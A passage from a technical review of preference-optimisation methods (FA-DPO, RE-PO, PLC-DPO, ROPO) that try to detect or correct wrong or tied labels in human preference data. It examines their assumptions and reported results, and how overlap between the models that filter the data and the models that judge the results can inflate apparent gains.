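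### Error rates that differ between pairs or annotators

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), models what causes an error, which PerpCorrect and ROPO do not. It assumes that a labeller first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the choice is then reversed with a probability ε that depends on the pair. It estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the average of the two responses' values and the absolute difference between them.

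After a short warm-up, FA-DPO alternates between two updates. The first fits a logistic regression that predicts each pair's flip probability, ε, from the features. The second trains the language model with the exact likelihood from the analysis of random flips, using each pair's own ε. A label has no effect at ε = 0.5, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so training favours the response labelled as rejected.

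The features let FA-DPO assign a higher error rate ε to pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. They do not record which response is longer, and ε is the same whichever response is truly better. FA-DPO can therefore model errors that vary with difficulty, length or fluency, but not labellers who wrongly favour long responses and rarely make the opposite mistake.

On unaltered UltraFeedback, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO. But its answers were no better with FA-DPO than with DPO, beating the starting model's answers in 66.9% and 67.0% of comparisons respectively.

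FA-DPO's advantage was much larger when Xu and colleagues added flips. At a flip rate of 40%, it ranked 70.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. They generated these flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits, although they gave the fitted model only the length features. The test shows that FA-DPO works when its assumptions are roughly right, but real errors may follow other patterns.

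Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, make the error rate depend on the annotator instead. Each annotator k has a reliability η_k, the estimated probability that one of that person's labels is correct, which starts at 0.9. For each label, RE-PO combines this estimate with the model's current margin to calculate the probability that the label is correct:

w = η_k σ(m) / [η_k σ(m) + (1 − η_k)σ(−m)].

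When reliability is 0.9, w is 0.9 for a margin of zero and 0.31 for a margin of −3. The loss weights the recorded label by w and the opposite label by 1 − w. RE-PO then moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels and repeats the process with the next batch.

When η_k is above one half, a low w cannot reverse the direction of training, contrary to what Cao and colleagues write, because the net push towards the recorded label, w − σ(m), is always positive. At a reliability of 0.9 and a margin of −3, this push is 0.26, compared with 0.95 under DPO. The gradient is the same as FA-DPO's with ε = 1 − η_k, so both methods mostly work by reducing the influence of labels that conflict with the model's ranking.

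One example from the RE-PO paper shows the kind of labelling error the method can catch. A prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. Both responses gave the right number, but the rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one then invented and answered a long series of further questions. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%, using datasets of responses to UltraFeedback prompts with no added label flips. These datasets do not identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one annotator. Mistral's result depended heavily on the starting value for the annotator's reliability, and with three other values its win rate was only about 31%.

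MultiPref provides a better test of estimating each annotator's reliability, because it identifies 227 annotators. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The comparison is with ordinary DPO, so it does not show how much of the gain came from estimating individual reliabilities and how much from giving suspect labels less weight in general. It is also unclear whether annotators with low estimated reliability were careless. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in MultiPref concerned taste or unclear prompts, and RE-PO would give a low reliability estimate to any annotator whose taste was consistent but differed from the model's.

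### Clean, flipped or tied

A method that only decides whether a label is right or wrong has no good option for a pair without a winner. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility. For every pair, PLC-DPO divides a total weight of 1 between three states, each with its own loss:

| State | Evidence for it | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Margin well above the recent average | −log σ(m) | Strengthens the recorded preference |
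| Flipped | Margin well below the recent average | −log σ(−m) | Strengthens the opposite preference |
| Tied | Margin close to the recent average | log(1 + e^\|m\|) | Pushes the margin towards zero |

The method begins with ordinary DPO, then gradually mixes in the weighted sum of these losses. It uses the new losses most for pairs in which one state clearly dominates. Comparing margins with a running average keeps the weights on a stable scale as margins grow, but it also means a positive margin can count as evidence of a flip if most other margins are larger.

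Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, base model and test set, and retested earlier methods under the same conditions. On average, a reward model scored PLC-DPO's answers higher than DPO's in 60.5% of comparisons. In the table, 50% means no difference from DPO on the same data.

| Method | All combinations | Nectar | ORPO-mix | HH-Golden | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
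| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 50.4% | 48.0% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 59.6% |

Neither ROPO nor RE-PO consistently beat DPO here, despite the gains reported in their own papers. All datasets shared one set of training settings, which may have suited some methods better than others, and RE-PO's own results were sensitive to settings. But if a method helps only after careful tuning, its success is weak evidence that the data contain the particular kind of label error it is meant to repair.

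PLC-DPO's results on Nectar and ORPO-mix fit its assumptions well. Cho and colleagues describe these datasets as comparatively clean, and the method made almost no difference there. When they flipped 30% of the labels, its win rate against DPO, averaged over three test sets, rose to 72.3% for Nectar and 69.5% for ORPO-mix. Since the method can counter random flips, the lack of a gain on the original data suggests that such flips are rare in both datasets.

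However, PLC-DPO had its largest lead on HH-Golden, which probably has few random label errors. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, ordinary DPO ranked 98.9% of the dataset's unaltered test pairs correctly. PLC-DPO may help there by limiting how far DPO moves the model, which could improve answers even when all labels are correct.

The evidence for the tied state is mixed. When the researchers replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO, up from 58.3% without the replacements. But on the original data, removing the tied state lowered a smaller model's average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. The method gave only slightly more weight to the tied state when MultiPref's annotators mostly saw a tie (0.10) than when they all agreed on a winner (0.08).

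The importance of the flipped state seems to conflict with PrefCleanBench, where removal usually worked better than flipping. PLC-DPO flips only part of a label's weight and can revise this during training, which may reduce the harm from mistakes. If part of PLC-DPO's benefit comes from limiting how much DPO changes the model, the success of the flipped state is also weaker evidence of how many labels were reversed.

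### Wrong labels and hard labels

ROPO, FA-DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO all rely on the margin of the model being trained, and PerpCorrect relies on the probabilities of a similar model. A strongly negative margin can mean either that the label is wrong or that it is correct and the model has not yet learned it. The gradient of the DPO loss has the same ambiguity. A method that discards or reverses both kinds of label loses the correct ones that the model could learn the most from.

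Several of the papers tested how well their methods find labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped. In the ROPO paper's test on Reddit summaries, among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, 60% had flipped labels when the model was trained with ROPO, compared with 34% when it was trained with DPO. The other 40% of the pairs ROPO would discard had labels that the researchers had not flipped.

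Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to ROPO's loss, which they say separates wrong labels from correct ones better. But for any single model, both losses fall as the margin grows, so both would select the same pairs for removal. The improvement must come from training, where ROPO's loss gives less weight to labels that contradict the model. The model therefore learns fewer of the flipped labels, and the margins on flipped pairs stay low.

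PLC-DPO's figures show the problem of mistaken corrections more clearly. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the average weight on the flipped state was 0.47 for those pairs and 0.20 for the rest. There were four times as many untouched pairs, so they received about 62% of the total weight on that state. Some of them may have had wrong labels to begin with, but many were probably just difficult. A flipped pair had a higher weight than an untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

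Cho and colleagues recognise that a method like PLC-DPO can reinforce its own early mistakes, as self-labelling can. They respond that it makes few corrections early on, with the first fifth of training accounting for only 1.9% of the total correction weight. When they extended the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training, the method found flipped labels about as well as before and the model's answers improved slightly.

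This resolves the concern about an untrained model's arbitrary first guesses. It does not help with systematic bias, because a longer period of ordinary DPO gives the model more time to learn the bias before corrections begin. Correct labels that go against the bias will then look like mistakes, as apparently happened with Dr. DPO in the experiment with labels flipped by length.

The papers acknowledge part of this problem. Cho and colleagues note that the margin may be misleading when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could treat wrong labels as reliable if it starts from a badly misaligned model, though they report not seeing this with the instruction-tuned models they used. Their theorem that RE-PO recovers each annotator's true reliability assumes a model that already predicts the true preferences perfectly. PerpCorrect's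 50 checked pairs give it some protection, but only if whoever checks them does not share the bias.

### When the filter resembles the evaluator

Filters built from outside reward models avoid relying on the model in training, but they can pass their own biases on to the data. If the evaluator has the same biases, the cleaned data will appear better than they are. PrefCleanBench has some overlap between filters and evaluators. GPT-4o both filtered the data and judged the trained models, using the same prompt. One of the six voting models also belonged to the QRM family, as did an extra reward model that Yeh and Li used to check their results.

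Using the same model to filter the data and judge the results did not guarantee success. With GPT-4o in both roles, the trained models won or tied only 49% of comparisons on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. Flipping the labels that a majority of the committee judged wrong lowered the main reward model's score on three of the four datasets. If shared preferences explained the whole benefit of voting, flipping should have worked about as well as removal, because it keeps all the data and makes every label agree with at least half of the committee.

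Yeh and Li also scored the trained models with OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data designed to reduce such biases. It gave higher scores to models trained after majority-vote removal than to those trained without cleaning on all four datasets, while the related QRM model did so on only three. This makes a purely circular result less likely, but it does not show that the filter left length or flattery unchanged. Showing that would require measuring both in the data and the answers. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can introduce biases or remove minority views.

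PLC-DPO's lead over DPO depended heavily on the judge. The main judge was a reward model from the Skywork family, which also served as the "independent" check on which labels were wrong. With this model as judge, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller set of answers, the rates fell to 56.8% and 61.3%.

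GPT-4 supplied the scores used to label UltraFeedback and also judged ROPO's answers, so there is a similar overlap even without a filter. A method that learns GPT-4's preferences more faithfully, including its biases, would win more of those comparisons. Human judgements can expose biases that people do not share with AI judges, but these tests make little use of them. In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH and reported substantial agreement.
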